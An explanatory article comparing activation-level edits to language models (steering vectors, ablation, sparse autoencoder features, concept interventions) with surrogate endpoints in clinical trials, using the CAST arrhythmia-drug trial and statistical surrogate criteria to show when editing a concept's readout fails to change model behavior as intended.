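# When editing a model's intermediate concepts changes its behavior as intended

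## What an edit to an intermediate concept is, and what it is meant to change

A neural network turns an input into an output through many intermediate calculations. Interpretability researchers, who study the insides of such networks, have found that some of the intermediate values correspond to concepts people can name, such as "has a red wing" or "this is an emergency". This suggests that people could correct or control a model by changing the value that represents a concept and letting the rest of the network compute the answer from the new value. Sometimes the model's behavior changes as intended. At other times it stays the same, changes in the wrong direction, or changes in ways nobody intended.

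Medicine has long faced a similar problem. Clinical trials often cannot run long enough to count strokes or deaths, so doctors measure a surrogate endpoint, something intermediate such as blood pressure, and expect the outcome to improve when the surrogate does. That expectation can be wrong. In the surrogate paradox, a treatment improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate is associated with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse.

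### One message through a network

A model that sorts messages from patients should tell a woman to call an ambulance if she writes that her chest has felt tight since the morning and her left arm is numb. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tried edits on a similar task, using 400 short cases that physicians had labelled as hazardous or benign. The example here is one of their models, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, an ordinary language model of modest size.

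The software splits the message into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a list of 3,584 numbers. The lists pass through 28 layers. In each layer, an attention block moves information between tokens, a second block (the MLP) transforms each token's list separately, and each block adds its results to the lists. The numbers at any layer are the model's activations, written h. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into a score for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text, and repeats until the reply is complete.

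None of the 3,584 positions is labelled "emergency". The survey *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann et al., 2026) explains that a single position often responds to several unrelated things, and that concepts more often lie along directions, which are weighted combinations of many positions. To find such a direction, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that takes h as input. A linear probe computes the score w·h + b, where training on labelled messages sets the weights w and the constant b. A high score means "emergency". This score, the measured level of the concept inside the model, is called the concept's readout.

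A good probe shows that the information is present at that layer, but later layers may not use it. A direction can correlate with a concept without influencing the reply.

### Four ways to edit

Adding a steering vector is the simplest edit. Researchers average the activations over many emergency messages, subtract the average over routine ones, and call the difference v. While the model runs, they replace the activation h with h + αv, where α sets the strength of the edit. A negative α moves the activation away from the concept.

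Ablation removes a component of the network or a direction in its activations. Ablating a component means setting its contribution to zero or to its average over many inputs. Ablating a direction v of length one means replacing the activation h with h − (h·v)v, which leaves nothing along v.

A sparse autoencoder rewrites h as a longer list of features, few of which are active at once. In its basic form, an encoder computes f = ReLU(W<sub>e</sub>(h − b<sub>d</sub>) + b<sub>e</sub>), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and a decoder approximates h as W<sub>d</sub>f + b<sub>d</sub>. The W's and b's come from training. If one feature is active mainly on emergencies, a researcher can fix it at a high value, decode, and pass the result to the next layer.

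A concept bottleneck model is trained to predict named concepts first and then answer from them. Basu and colleagues used one, Steerling-8B, with 33,732 medical concepts, each with a value between 0 and 1. In such a model, a person can directly overwrite the value of a concept, which is called a concept intervention.

Most of these edits leave much of a layer's activations unchanged. Everything the model computes from a message must pass through each full layer, so replacing all the activations at one layer with those from another message gives exactly the other message's output. But an edit along one direction leaves the other 3,583 dimensions unchanged, and they may still carry information about the tight chest and the numb arm to later layers. Any such path around the edited variable is called a bypass.

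### Adding a vector is not setting a concept

Adding αv raises the probe's score for "this is an emergency" by α(w·v) on every message, whether the case is mild or grave, so a grave case may end up with a score that no real message produces. This differs from changing "this is an emergency" from false to true in the ordinary sense, which would change only that fact.

Adding v also changes other readouts. Suppose a second probe, with weights u, measures whether the writer is frightened. Its score changes by α(u·v), which is zero only if u and v are perpendicular. People who write about emergencies tend to be frightened, so the averaged difference v will probably include a component for fear.

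A researcher can reach a chosen level c exactly by adding (c − w·h − b)w/‖w‖² instead of αv, which adjusts the size of the edit for each message. But the fear score still changes whenever u and w are not orthogonal, and later layers can mix what was separate at the point of the edit.

*From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that autoencoder features could respond to a single concept and still affect others when edited. The paper used sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and most of the features it tested responded to only one of these concepts. The team set the best feature for each concept to five times its maximum natural value, then divided the effect on that concept by the summed effects on the others. The average ratios ran from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the model and the autoencoder. A ratio below 1 means that the side effects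 together exceeded the intended effect, though no single one necessarily did, and five times the maximum is a large change.

An edit can also change behaviors it was not meant to change. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, scored 67 behaviors in three models while steering one at a time. Each steered behavior produced statistically detectable shifts in roughly 22 to 33 others, typically by 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale. Two behaviors can also affect each other in opposite directions. In one model, steering toward thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, while steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

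### Treatment, surrogate, outcome

The medical vocabulary maps onto these experiments as follows.

| In a trial | In a model | In the triage example |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | Edit | Adding the emergency vector |
| Surrogate endpoint | Readout | The emergency probe's score |
| Outcome | Behavior | Whether the reply urges immediate care |

In the ideal case, the treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogate. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (2025) calls this a perfect surrogate. For a model, that would mean the emergency vector changes the advice only by changing the level of "emergency", and not through fear or a general tone of alarm.

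The match is imperfect because a drug has to lower blood pressure through the body's own workings, whereas an edit can change the readout directly. If v and w point in similar directions, the probe's score at the edited layer rises by arithmetic alone, so the rise isn't evidence of anything. A readout taken later in the computation is more informative. Ong and colleagues took theirs four or five layers after the edit. Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, went further and fed the finished text back through the unedited model.

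Even that readout can change with little change in behavior. While two reasoning models wrote about a mathematical concept, Gangloff steered them toward a broader concept that includes it. For comparison, he inserted a single sentence about the broader concept into unsteered text. The sentence raised the readout by 0.15 standard deviations, and another language model acting as judge detected the difference. Steering raised the readout more, by 0.21 standard deviations, but the judge detected almost no difference.

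### Three claims about one result

Suppose the emergency vector works, and the model tells the woman to call an ambulance. Someone might conclude any of three things, each of which needs different evidence: that the edit changes behavior (control), that it does so through the concept of an emergency (mediation), or that the model relies on this concept even without the edit (natural use).

*Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) examines steering, in which the experimenter replaces h with h + αv and sees the output change with α. This shows that adding v can control the output under the test conditions. Papers then often report that the model "represents honesty" or "has a refusal variable", which means that v corresponds to a variable the model uses in its own computation. But v may combine several concepts, other vectors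 may have the same effect, and the effect may depend on peculiarities of the test prompts. Joshi and colleagues would want evidence that the vector works on other kinds of input, affects a limited part of the network, and combines predictably with the model's other computations. In a pilot review of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, they judged that about half could be read as claiming more than the method had shown.

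Mediation is hard to establish from outputs alone, and Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) give a mathematical reason in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*. For small edits, the change in the output scores is approximately αJv, where J is the matrix of sensitivities of those scores to h. If some other vector v₀ has Jv₀ = 0, then v and v + v₀ produce the same change, and no test of outputs can determine which one represents the concept. But J differs from prompt to prompt, and v₀ would have to have no effect on any of them, so the safer reading is that many different vectors are nearly interchangeable. The experiments add less than the mathematical argument, because the main one finds that adding random directions to v changes little, which one would expect of most small random additions anyway.

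Editing a direction can strongly change a model's output even when the model does not naturally use that direction. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how this can happen with patching, a common kind of edit in which the experimenter copies the level along one direction from a run on a different input. The paper considers a direction made of two parts. One part varies from input to input but has no effect on anything later. The other part is dormant, meaning that it hardly varies in normal operation, but it would affect the output if it did. Because the edit writes the inert part's difference between the two runs along the combined direction, some of that difference lands in the dormant part and changes the output. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that, in the 2023 paper, patching one such direction cut the score gap between two candidate answers by 46.7 percent,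 while patching the whole block that contained it gave −8 percent on the same measure.

Evidence that a model naturally uses a concept is better when it combines an edit with observation of the unedited model. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They asked the model to choose between pairs of activities and turned the choices into ratings. Without steering, the readout for "blissful" rose with an activity's rating (a correlation of 0.71) and the readout for "hostile" fell (−0.74). Steering with "blissful" then raised the ratings of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered them by 303. Across 35 emotions, the strength of the natural correlation predicted the size of the steering effect, with a correlation of 0.85. If steering had only activated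 a dormant pathway, there would be no particular reason to expect this agreement. However, the steering vectors were large, at half the typical length of the activations, and removing the emotion directions from otherwise normal runs would test natural use more directly.

### What "reliably" means

An edit reliably changes behavior if it moves the behavior in the intended direction on most inputs, works at a usable strength, has a larger effect than a random control edit, and causes no unwanted changes elsewhere.

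An edit can improve a model's average behavior and still fail on individual inputs. If an edit corrects the advice on 30 of 100 emergency messages but makes it wrong on 20 others, the average improves, but a clinic would still be unwise to use the edited model.

As steering gets stronger, its effect often rises and then falls. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) found this pattern in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* when they steered models toward concepts such as Paris. Past a certain point, stronger steering degraded the output as a whole. The usable range can be narrow. In the larger of Gangloff's two models, it ran from about 0.15 to 0.55 times the typical length of the activations, and beyond that the text became incoherent. Strengths in raw units are not comparable between models, because their activations differ in size.

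The random control tests whether any disturbance of the same size would have had the same effect. Researchers repeat the edit with a random direction, or with randomly chosen concepts, and compare the results. In *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026), a vector for explaining by analogy raised a quality score from about 3.22 to 3.94, while random vectors of the same length left it at 3.22. Random edits sometimes change behavior too. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a random direction lowered the measured behavior by nearly 7 percentage points. Compared with that random direction, the concept direction raised the behavior by about 24 points and lowered it by about 18. Comparing it only with the unedited model would have misjudged both effects.

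Passing this test is necessary but not very demanding. In a space of d dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and any given one is typically about 1/√d, or 0.017 for the triage model, so a random direction has little effect on the concept or on any other particular concept. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) used a stricter control for a vector meant to make a model less sycophantic. They rebuilt the vector from the same pairs of examples after swapping the labels within randomly chosen pairs, and adjusted every vector's strength so that all disturbed unrelated prompts equally. The real vector beat all 320 random directions, but four of the 320 relabelled vectors beat it, enough for it to miss the threshold set in advance. However, all four pointed in much the same direction as the real vector, so the stricter control still contained much of what the relabelling was meant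 to remove.

Unwanted changes are hard to rule out because an experimenter only finds the ones she measures. An emergency vector strong enough to make the model catch every heart attack might also make it send people with a mild cold to hospital, and a test set of only emergencies would not reveal this. Existing benchmarks have similar gaps. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) points out that AxBench, which covers 500 steering targets, checks for side effects only in fluency and instruction following.

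## Heart drugs that suppressed irregular beats and raised deaths

An experimenter who measures only the readout will miss harm that appears only in the outcome. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began in 1987, found such harm when it tested drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats in people recovering from heart attacks. The drugs suppressed the irregular beats, but patients who took them died at more than twice the rate of patients on placebo.

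### Why doctors expected the drugs to save lives

A heart attack often damages the heart's muscle and electrical system. A ventricle, one of the two main pumping chambers, may then contract before it has had time to fill, which doctors call a ventricular extra beat. Leefmann (2021), in *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*, quotes Jeremy Howick's standard account of how extra beats can turn into ventricular fibrillation, disordered electrical activity that soon kills unless someone shocks the heart. Howick adds that large population studies linked 25 to 50 percent of sudden cardiac deaths to irregular rhythms. So it seemed that a drug that suppressed extra beats would prevent some of these deaths.

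A badly damaged heart might both produce extra beats and be likely to stop, so the beats could be a symptom of the danger rather than a cause. According to NHLBI's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Pilot Study (CAPS)*, a record kept by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, population studies suggested that complex extra beats contributed to the risk of sudden death independently of the damage. But several long-term drug trials, each with at least 100 patients, had found no statistically significant effect on deaths. The institute gave four possible explanations: the trials used the wrong drugs, they had too few patients, they chose the wrong patients, or the treatment did not improve survival.

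The trial's pilot study recruited patients from 1983 to 1985, mainly to help choose which drugs to test. Researchers randomly assigned 502 patients to one of four drugs or a placebo and followed each for a year. Three of the drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, suppressed extra beats well enough to advance to the main trial. *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* reports no indication of major toxicity in the pilot.

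By then doctors were prescribing such drugs more and more. According to a history by Bennett Holman, as retold by Leefmann, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and drug companies organized a conference to decide whether companies seeking approval had to show fewer deaths or only fewer extra beats. Most speakers favored the second measure, which was cheaper, and Holman says the chairman, who had company support, headed off critical discussion. The FDA accepted suppression of extra beats as the endpoint, although several of its own members acknowledged that it did not guarantee a benefit. Even Bernard Lown, a leading proponent of the theory that extra beats trigger sudden death, thought only a minority of patients needed treatment for them.

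### The trial

According to the sponsor's summary, *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, patients had at least six extra beats an hour on a portable heart monitor, with mild symptoms or none. Their hearts also had to pump less well than normal, as measured by the ejection fraction, the share of its blood that the ventricle pushes out with each beat. This had to be at most 55 percent for patients within 90 days of their heart attack and at most 40 percent for later patients.

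Before randomization, doctors openly gave patients a study drug and monitored their heart rhythms. Patients entered the randomized trial only if they tolerated the drug and it reduced their extra beats by at least 80 percent and their runs of rapid beats by at least 90 percent. They were then randomly assigned to the drug or a placebo, and neither they nor their doctors knew which. *Preliminary report* (1989) states that 1,727 of the 2,309 patients who had started the open phase, or 75 percent, had entered the trial by March 30, 1989.

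The investigators stopped the encainide and flecainide arms that spring. By then, 56 of 730 patients on the two drugs had died, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo (relative risk 2.5, 95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). The final analysis covered 1,498 patients followed for an average of ten months. Journal Watch, a digest of medical research, reports that 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. The causes of death were as follows.

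| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from irregular rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Deaths from other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Deaths from other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

This comes to about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. The drugs increased the kind of death they were supposed to prevent. A second trial continued testing the third drug, moricizine, and also stopped early because of excess deaths.

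Pratt and Moye (1990) point out in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* that before CAST, the companies' databases on encainide and flecainide covered more than 3,000 patients and showed no sign that the drugs raised deaths. They also note that the excess deaths occurred throughout the follow-up, so doctors could not have avoided them just by watching patients closely in the first days.

### What selecting on success shows

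A treatment can fail to improve an outcome because it did not change the surrogate enough. CAST's design largely rules out this explanation, because every patient in the trial proper, including those given placebo, had already taken a study drug and shown the required drop in extra beats. The two groups differed in whether patients kept taking a drug.

The test came at the start, so it does not prove that the suppression lasted ten months. Extra beats also vary from day to day, and some people who join a trial because of a high count would have had a lower one later anyway. But neither point explains the deaths, because a drug that had stopped working would have left patients no worse off than a placebo.

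The selection also picked out patients with a good outlook. *Events in the cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (1991) reports a one-year death rate of 3.9 percent on placebo, low for people who had recently had heart attacks. Pratt and Moye found that the placebo patients died from irregular rhythms at about the same rate as patients in earlier trials who had no ventricular arrhythmia. In CAST and its successor together, the risk of arrhythmic death or cardiac arrest was 0.59 times as high in patients whose extra beats were easy to suppress as in those whose extra beats were hard to suppress. Adjusting for other differences between the groups raised this figure only to 0.66.

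The patients whose extra beats responded to the drugs would have done comparatively well without them, and the drugs killed some of these patients. Without a placebo group, a doctor would have seen only that fewer responders died than non-responders, and would naturally have concluded that suppressing the beats saved lives.

An experimenter can make the same mistake with a model. Suppose she adds the emergency vector to 1,000 messages, keeps the 750 on which a later readout rises most, and reports that the model gives good advice on them. The model might have given good advice on those messages without the edit. CAST avoided this problem by selecting patients first and then randomly choosing who stayed on the drug. The equivalent for a model is to run the selected messages with and without the edit.

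### Blood pressure, a surrogate that held up

Ellenberg (1993), in *Surrogate endpoints*, observes that lowering a patient's blood pressure doesn't immediately make her feel or function any better. Yet makers of new blood pressure drugs needed only to show that the drugs lowered blood pressure, and did not have to count heart attacks and strokes.

Blood pressure had this standing because trials had already shown that lowering it reduced the risk of heart attack and stroke. Ellenberg cites an overview of randomized drug trials by Collins and colleagues (1990) and two large trials published in 1991, one in the United States and one in Sweden, both in older patients. For extra beats, researchers had shown only that people who had more of them died more often, and no trial had shown that suppressing the beats with a drug made people live longer.

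Even good evidence of this kind applies mainly to treatments like those in the trials. Ellenberg warns that a surrogate that suits one class of treatments may not suit another that works by a different mechanism. For example, a new drug that lowered blood pressure but also poisoned the heart would still pass a test that measured only blood pressure. Similarly, if adding the emergency vector reliably improves a model's advice, that is some evidence about similar vectors, but much weaker evidence about fixing an autoencoder feature at a high value, even if both edits raise the same probe's score by the same amount.

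Ellenberg also describes treatments that changed either a laboratory marker or patients' health, but not both. In a large trial in people who had HIV but no symptoms, zidovudine affected the count of CD4+ cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys, but not the progress of the disease or the number of deaths. In chronic granulomatous disease, an immune disorder, interferon gamma protected patients well against serious bacterial infections but did not change the laboratory markers that were supposed to explain its benefit. A researcher who chose edits to a model by their effect on a probe would make both kinds of error, keeping edits that change the probe's output but not the model's behavior, and rejecting edits that change the behavior as intended but not the probe's output.

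### How two good effects can make a bad one

Chen, Geng and Jia (2007) named the surrogate paradox in *Criteria for surrogate end points*. In their strict version, a treatment improves the surrogate, and improving the surrogate improves the true outcome on average, yet the treatment makes that outcome worse. They showed that this can happen even when the surrogate meets formal criteria of the time, such as statistical ones in the tradition of the Prentice criteria. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) defines the paradox in terms of average causal effects, each of which is the average outcome if everyone received the treatment minus the average outcome if nobody did.

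Some algebra shows how the signs can come apart. For an input i, let a<sub>i</sub> be the edit's effect on the concept, b<sub>i</sub> the effect on the output of raising the concept by one unit, and d<sub>i</sub> the edit's effect on the output through any bypass. If these effects simply add up, the edit changes the output on that input by a<sub>i</sub>b<sub>i</sub> + d<sub>i</sub>. Averaged over all inputs, the change is

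ā·b̄ + cov(a, b) + d̄

where a bar marks an average. The covariance, cov(a, b), is positive if the edit tends to move the concept more on inputs where the concept helps more, and negative if it does the reverse.

Predicting the outcome from the surrogate means using ā·b̄ and ignoring the other terms. *Surrogate Measures and Consistent Surrogates* (VanderWeele, 2013) gives three ways this prediction can get the direction wrong. The treatment may have a harmful direct effect, which makes d̄ negative. A common cause of the surrogate and the outcome may distort the estimate of b̄. Or the treatment may change the surrogate in different people from those the surrogate helps, which makes the covariance negative.

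### A direct effect

Suppose the emergency vector raises the concept "this is an emergency" by one unit, which adds 0.5 to a score for how strongly the reply urges immediate care. But the vector's fear component makes the model comfort the writer instead of giving her instructions, which subtracts 0.8. The score changes by 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3. The emergency probe still shows a one-unit improvement because it does not measure fear.

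If both effects grow in proportion to the strength of the edit, a stronger edit makes the result worse. At double strength, the total is −0.6.

Ellenberg's example of diethylstilbestrol, a hormone once used against prostate cancer, fits this pattern closely. High doses shrank tumors and delayed the cancer's progress more than a low dose or a placebo. But patients on the low dose or the placebo lived longer, almost certainly because the drug was toxic to the heart.

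The deaths in CAST probably had a similar explanation, although nobody knew the mechanism when the trial ended. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a review by Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues (2026), describes the likely one. Flecainide blocks the channels that carry sodium into heart cells, which slows electrical impulses through the heart. Conduction is already uneven in tissue that is short of blood, and slowing it further can let an impulse circle back and excite the same tissue again, starting a dangerous arrhythmia. The drug also weakens the heart's contractions, which may have contributed to the 17 deaths from other heart causes, most of which followed a new heart attack with shock or chronic heart failure.

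On this account, the harm would be hard to separate from the benefit, because flecainide also suppresses arrhythmias largely by blocking sodium channels. A steering vector can have the same problem. Researchers can remove the fear component from an emergency vector if they know about it and can find its direction, but not if the later layers use one direction for both fear and emergency.

### A common cause

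A readout and an outcome can rise together because something else drives both. Suppose a researcher collects 2,000 messages describing real emergencies, half written clearly and half vaguely. Clear writing tends to turn the emergency concept on, and it also helps the model give the right advice for other reasons. Suppose too that turning the concept on lowers the chance of the right advice by 10 percentage points, whether the message is clear or vague. The table shows how many replies correctly urge immediate care.

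| | Clear messages | Vague messages | All messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept on | 765 of 900 (85%) | 5 of 100 (5%) | 770 of 1,000 (77%) |
| Concept off | 95 of 100 (95%) | 135 of 900 (15%) | 230 of 1,000 (23%) |

The researcher sees that, across all messages, the advice is right 77 percent of the time when the concept is on and 23 percent when it is off, so she edits the model to keep the concept on. The readout rises from 50 percent of messages to 100 percent, but the number of correct replies falls from 1,000 to 900. The edit has not made any vague message clearer, and no bypass is involved.

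This example falls outside Chen and colleagues' definition because the concept's true effect on the output is negative. It meets the looser definition, which requires only that a better surrogate is associated with a better outcome. Researchers cannot tell these two situations apart just by watching a model run without edits.

It is unclear which definition CAST meets. In *Prevalence, characteristics and significance of ventricular premature complexes and ventricular tachycardia*, Denes, Gillis and colleagues (1991) found that patients on the drugs were more likely to die or need resuscitation if they had more extra beats at the start of the trial, but found no such relation among those on placebo. If extra beats did not contribute to deaths in these patients, suppressing them brought no benefit that could offset the drugs' harm, and CAST is not an example of the paradox in the strict sense.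 But the placebo group had only 26 of these events, too few to detect a moderate relation reliably, and everyone in it had passed the suppression test.

The trial showed that taking the drugs increased deaths, but it could not show what suppressing the extra beats does on its own, because it randomized the drugs and not the beats. To learn that, researchers would have had to suppress the beats by some means with no other effect on the heart. A similar question remained about beta blockers, an older group of heart drugs that had reduced deaths. According to the sponsor's summary of CAST, it was unclear whether they did so by suppressing arrhythmias or in some other way.

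### Moving the concept on the wrong inputs

VanderWeele's remaining route requires neither a bypass nor a common cause, and the averages can look sound. Suppose a researcher tries the emergency vector on 100 messages where the emergency concept is off and counts a reply as good if its advice is right.

Thirty messages come from frightened people with minor ailments. The model rightly tells them to rest at home, but the edit turns the concept on and the model then tells them to go to hospital. Another 20 describe real emergencies. The edit turns the concept on here too, but the advice doesn't change because the model was already urging immediate care for other reasons. The last 50 describe emergencies in an understated way. Turning the concept on would correct the model's advice, but the edit doesn't turn it on.

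| Messages | Edit's effect on the concept | Effect on the output of turning the concept on | Edit's effect on the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minor ailments | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| 20 plain emergencies | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 understated emergencies | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Average over 100 | +0.50 | +0.20 | −0.30 |

The edit turns the concept on in 50 of the 100 messages, so its average effect on the concept is +0.50. Turning the concept on in every message would spoil 30 replies and correct 50, so the concept's average effect on the output is +0.20. Multiplying the two averages gives a predicted gain of 0.10. The edit actually spoils 30 replies and corrects none, an effect of −0.30. The difference between the actual and predicted effects, −0.40, is the covariance between the edit's effect on the concept and the concept's effect on the output.

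Looking only at the edited runs would be more misleading. Replies are right for 20 of the 50 messages where the concept is now on, and for none of the 50 where it is still off. The concept therefore appears to help, even though the edit reduced the number of right answers from 50 to 20.

The same vector can turn a concept on in some messages but not others because their starting scores differ. A frightened message about a minor ailment may start just below the level that counts as "on", while an understated message about a heart attack may start far below it. A stronger edit could then help. If it also turned the concept on in the last 50 messages, and did nothing else, it would spoil 30 replies and correct 50, bringing the total effect to +0.20. With the harmful direct effect described earlier, a stronger edit only did more damage, so testing several strengths can help tell the two problems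 apart.

A similar mismatch may have affected CAST. The drugs most easily suppressed extra beats in patients at comparatively low risk. If suppression would have helped anyone, it may have been the patients whose extra beats the drugs could not suppress, but the trial did not test this.

Later studies of flecainide also suggest that the harm depends on the patient. Karakasis and colleagues describe a group of 3,445 patients on flecainide or drugs of the same class. Among those with obstructed coronary arteries, patients taking these drugs had worse event-free survival than patients taking sotalol, a different heart drug (hazard ratio 3.80). Among selected patients whose arteries were not obstructed and who had no history of ventricular tachycardia (a rapid rhythm that starts in the ventricles), the researchers found no increase in deaths. Doctors had chosen which drug each patient received,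 so these observational comparisons suggest which patients are at greater risk but don't establish who can take flecainide safely.

Doctors cannot directly count the patients whose surrogate improves while the treatment harms them, because no patient lives through the same ten months both on the drug and off it. They can only estimate limits on the proportion of such patients. According to *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026), Ma and colleagues worked out the tightest possible limits in 2021. Experimenters who edit models, however, can run the same message with and without the edit, several times each if the model chooses its words partly at random, and count how many replies got worse while the readout improved.

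## Statistical tests of an intermediate measure, applied to models

In 1989, the biostatistician Ross Prentice published a strict definition of a surrogate endpoint and a way to check whether a measure meets it. Statisticians have since proposed many other tests, and *Informed decision‐making* (Weir and Taylor, 2022) lists more than thirty methods. Four ideas from this literature carry over well to models. All four use the same records: whether the researcher applied the edit, the level of the readout, and what the model then did.

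The readout should come from a layer after the edit, at a point before the model writes its first word. Once the reply has begun, the model takes its own words as input, so a higher emergency score halfway through may be a result of the advice rather than its cause.

### Does the edit matter once the readout is known?

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, defined a measure as a surrogate for the true outcome if a test of the hypothesis that the treatment has no effect on the measure is also a valid test of the hypothesis that it has no effect on the outcome. The definition applies only to the treatments being compared. He wrote that blood pressure might be a surrogate when comparing two blood pressure drugs, but probably not when comparing two cholesterol drugs.

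A single trial can't check this definition directly, because it gives only one result for the surrogate and one for the outcome. Prentice therefore added criteria that researchers can check within a trial. He wrote them for the time until an event such as death. For a yes-or-no outcome Y, a surrogate S and a treatment Z, the two main ones become

P(Y = 1 | S, Z) = P(Y = 1 | S)

P(Y = 1 | S) ≠ P(Y = 1)

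The first criterion is met when runs with the same readout show the behavior equally often with and without the edit. The second is met when the readout predicts the behavior.

The link to the definition comes from writing the overall rate of the behavior as an average over readout levels:

P(Y = 1 | Z) = Σ<sub>s</sub> P(Y = 1 | S = s, Z) · P(S = s | Z)

If the first criterion holds, Z drops out of the first factor, and the edit can change the behavior only by changing how often each readout level occurs. An edit that doesn't change the readout therefore doesn't change the behavior. The converse, that a change in the readout implies a change in behavior, needs the second criterion and an assumption, which Prentice made, that effects on behavior don't exactly cancel. They could cancel if an edit raised the readout on half the messages and lowered it on the rest.

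The first criterion is hard to satisfy, as his example of breast cancer screening shows. Suppose researchers want to count diagnoses of advanced cancer instead of deaths. They must define "advanced" broadly enough that cancers outside the definition almost never kill, but narrowly enough that once a woman has an advanced cancer, having been in the screening program makes no difference to her survival. Broadening the definition makes the first requirement easier to meet but the second harder.

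To run the test on a model, a researcher applies the edit to a random half of the messages, groups all the runs by readout, and compares the behavior of edited and unedited runs within each group. The earlier example of clear and vague messages shows how this can mislead. When the emergency concept was on, the advice was right 77 percent of the time without the edit and 45 percent with the edit, which turned the concept on for every message. The example contained no bypass, but the criterion fails by 32 percentage points, which looks like strong evidence of one.

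The comparison goes wrong because the two groups contain different messages. Without the edit, the concept was on mainly for clear messages, whereas with the edit it was also on for the vague ones. In *Evaluating Causal Effect Predictiveness of Candidate Surrogate Endpoints*, Gilbert and Hudgens call the result of such a comparison a net effect, because it mixes the effect of the treatment with differences between the people compared. Random assignment doesn't prevent this, because the surrogate is measured after the treatment has acted. A difference between the groups can also produce the opposite error and hide a real bypass.

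A more basic difficulty is that a strong edit can push every message's readout above the highest level that occurs naturally, leaving no unedited runs with the same readout for comparison. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* describes Prentice's criteria as important in concept but of limited use in practice, and that assessment also seems fair for models.

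### How much of the effect does the readout explain?

Prentice's criterion requires the surrogate to account for the whole effect. Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin (1992), in *Statistical Validation of Intermediate Endpoints for Chronic Diseases*, proposed estimating the share it accounts for:

proportion explained = 1 − (effect after adjusting for the surrogate) / (total effect)

One example is a trial of the cholesterol-lowering drug cholestyramine in 3,806 men with high cholesterol. The drug changed the log odds of a heart attack or death from coronary disease by −0.261. After adjustment for cholesterol levels one year into the trial, the effect was −0.131, so cholesterol explained about half of the effect. But the 95 percent confidence interval for that share ran from 7 percent to 591 percent.

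The interval is wide because the formula divides by the drug's total effect, which was only about twice its standard error. Freedman and colleagues considered a surrogate that explained all of a drug's effect. They calculated that, with a total effect of two standard errors and other conditions like those of the cholesterol trial, researchers would have a 39 percent chance of showing that the surrogate explained at least half of the effect. With four standard errors, the chance would be 92 percent. An adjusted effect that isn't statistically significant is therefore weak evidence for a surrogate.

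In a model, a researcher can hold the readout fixed instead of adjusting for it. Suppose the emergency edit raises the share of replies that urge immediate care by 0.40. The researcher runs each message without the edit and records its emergency score at a later layer. She then runs it with the edit, but resets the score at that layer to the recorded value before the model continues. If the share still rises by 0.30, the proportion explained is 1 − 0.30/0.40 = 25 percent.

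Taylor, Wang and Thiébaut (2005) point out in *Counterfactual Links to the Proportion of Treatment Effect Explained by a Surrogate* that researchers could separate a drug's direct and indirect effects if they could block the surrogate's influence, but in trials they usually have no way to manipulate it. Without that manipulation, the estimated proportion of the drug's effect explained by the surrogate generally differs from the proportion that passes through it.

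Taylor and colleagues studied a version of the statistic that multiplies the treatment's effect on the surrogate by the association between surrogate and outcome in untreated patients, then divides by the total effect. In the example of the clear and vague messages, the edit turned the concept on in an extra 50 percent of messages and lowered the share of right replies by 5 percentage points. Without the edit, right advice was 54 percentage points more common when the concept was on. The statistic is therefore 0.50 × 0.54 / (−0.05) = −5.4, or −540 percent. The correct answer is 100 percent, because holding the concept at its unedited value would have removed the edit's whole effect.

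The proportion calculated by holding the readout fixed stops making sense as a share when the direct and indirect effects have opposite signs. In the earlier example of the fear component, the emergency concept added 0.5 to the score for urging care and fear subtracted 0.8, for a total of −0.3. With the emergency readout held fixed, the change would be −0.8, and the formula gives 1 − (−0.8)/(−0.3), or about −167 percent. Reporting the two effects separately is more informative.

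The proportion of the effect that the readout appears to explain can also depend on how the researcher isolates the readout. Suppose the model urges immediate care only if the edit raises both the emergency readout and a second signal. Resetting the readout during an edited run removes the whole effect, which suggests 100 percent. But copying the raised readout into an unedited run changes nothing, which suggests 0 percent. Freedman and colleagues recommend testing for such interactions before estimating a proportion. A researcher working on a model can do so by running both experiments.

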